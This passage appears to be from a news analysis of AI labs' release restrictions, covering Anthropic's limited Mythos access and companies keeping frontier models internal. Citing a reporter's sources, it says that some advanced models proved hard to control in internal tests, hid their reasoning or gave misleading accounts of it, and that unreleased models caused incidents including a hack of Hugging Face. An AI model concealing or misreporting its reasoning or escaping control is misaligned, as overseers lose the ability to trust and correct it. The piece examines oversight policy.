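Anthropic tied the end of the restriction to better safeguards but set no date. It opened general access within about two months, so it didn't use the danger as an excuse to keep the whole model secret indefinitely. It still limits the cybersecurity abilities to approved users, which will protect people less once others can match those abilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It would be reasonable to ask for a public review of the remaining limits during that time.

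### Models that stay inside the company

According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people at the companies are debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some think the companies should stop training new models altogether. Her sources said that researchers had found the most advanced models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

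A company that keeps an advanced model to itself can say it is being cautious, but it also gets to use the model while its competitors and the public can't. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. A company could use the same abilities to build its next model. Caution and competitive advantage therefore both favour withholding the model, so withholding it is poor evidence of which the company cares about more.

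Restricting a model to internal use makes sense if the worry is that criminals would misuse it. If the worry is that nobody can control the model, the restriction is not enough, because the model could do harm while employees are using it. Mills reports that unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

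Secrecy also makes these risks harder for outsiders to notice. The public at least knew what Mythos was and which companies were using it. If a company never announces a model, nobody outside can ask whether the restriction is too wide, too narrow or out of date. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. That fear also applies to models kept internal, because a company can profit from using them itself.

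An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses its own models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had recently delayed training a model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Delaying training is better evidence of caution than delaying release, because the company itself also has to go without the model.
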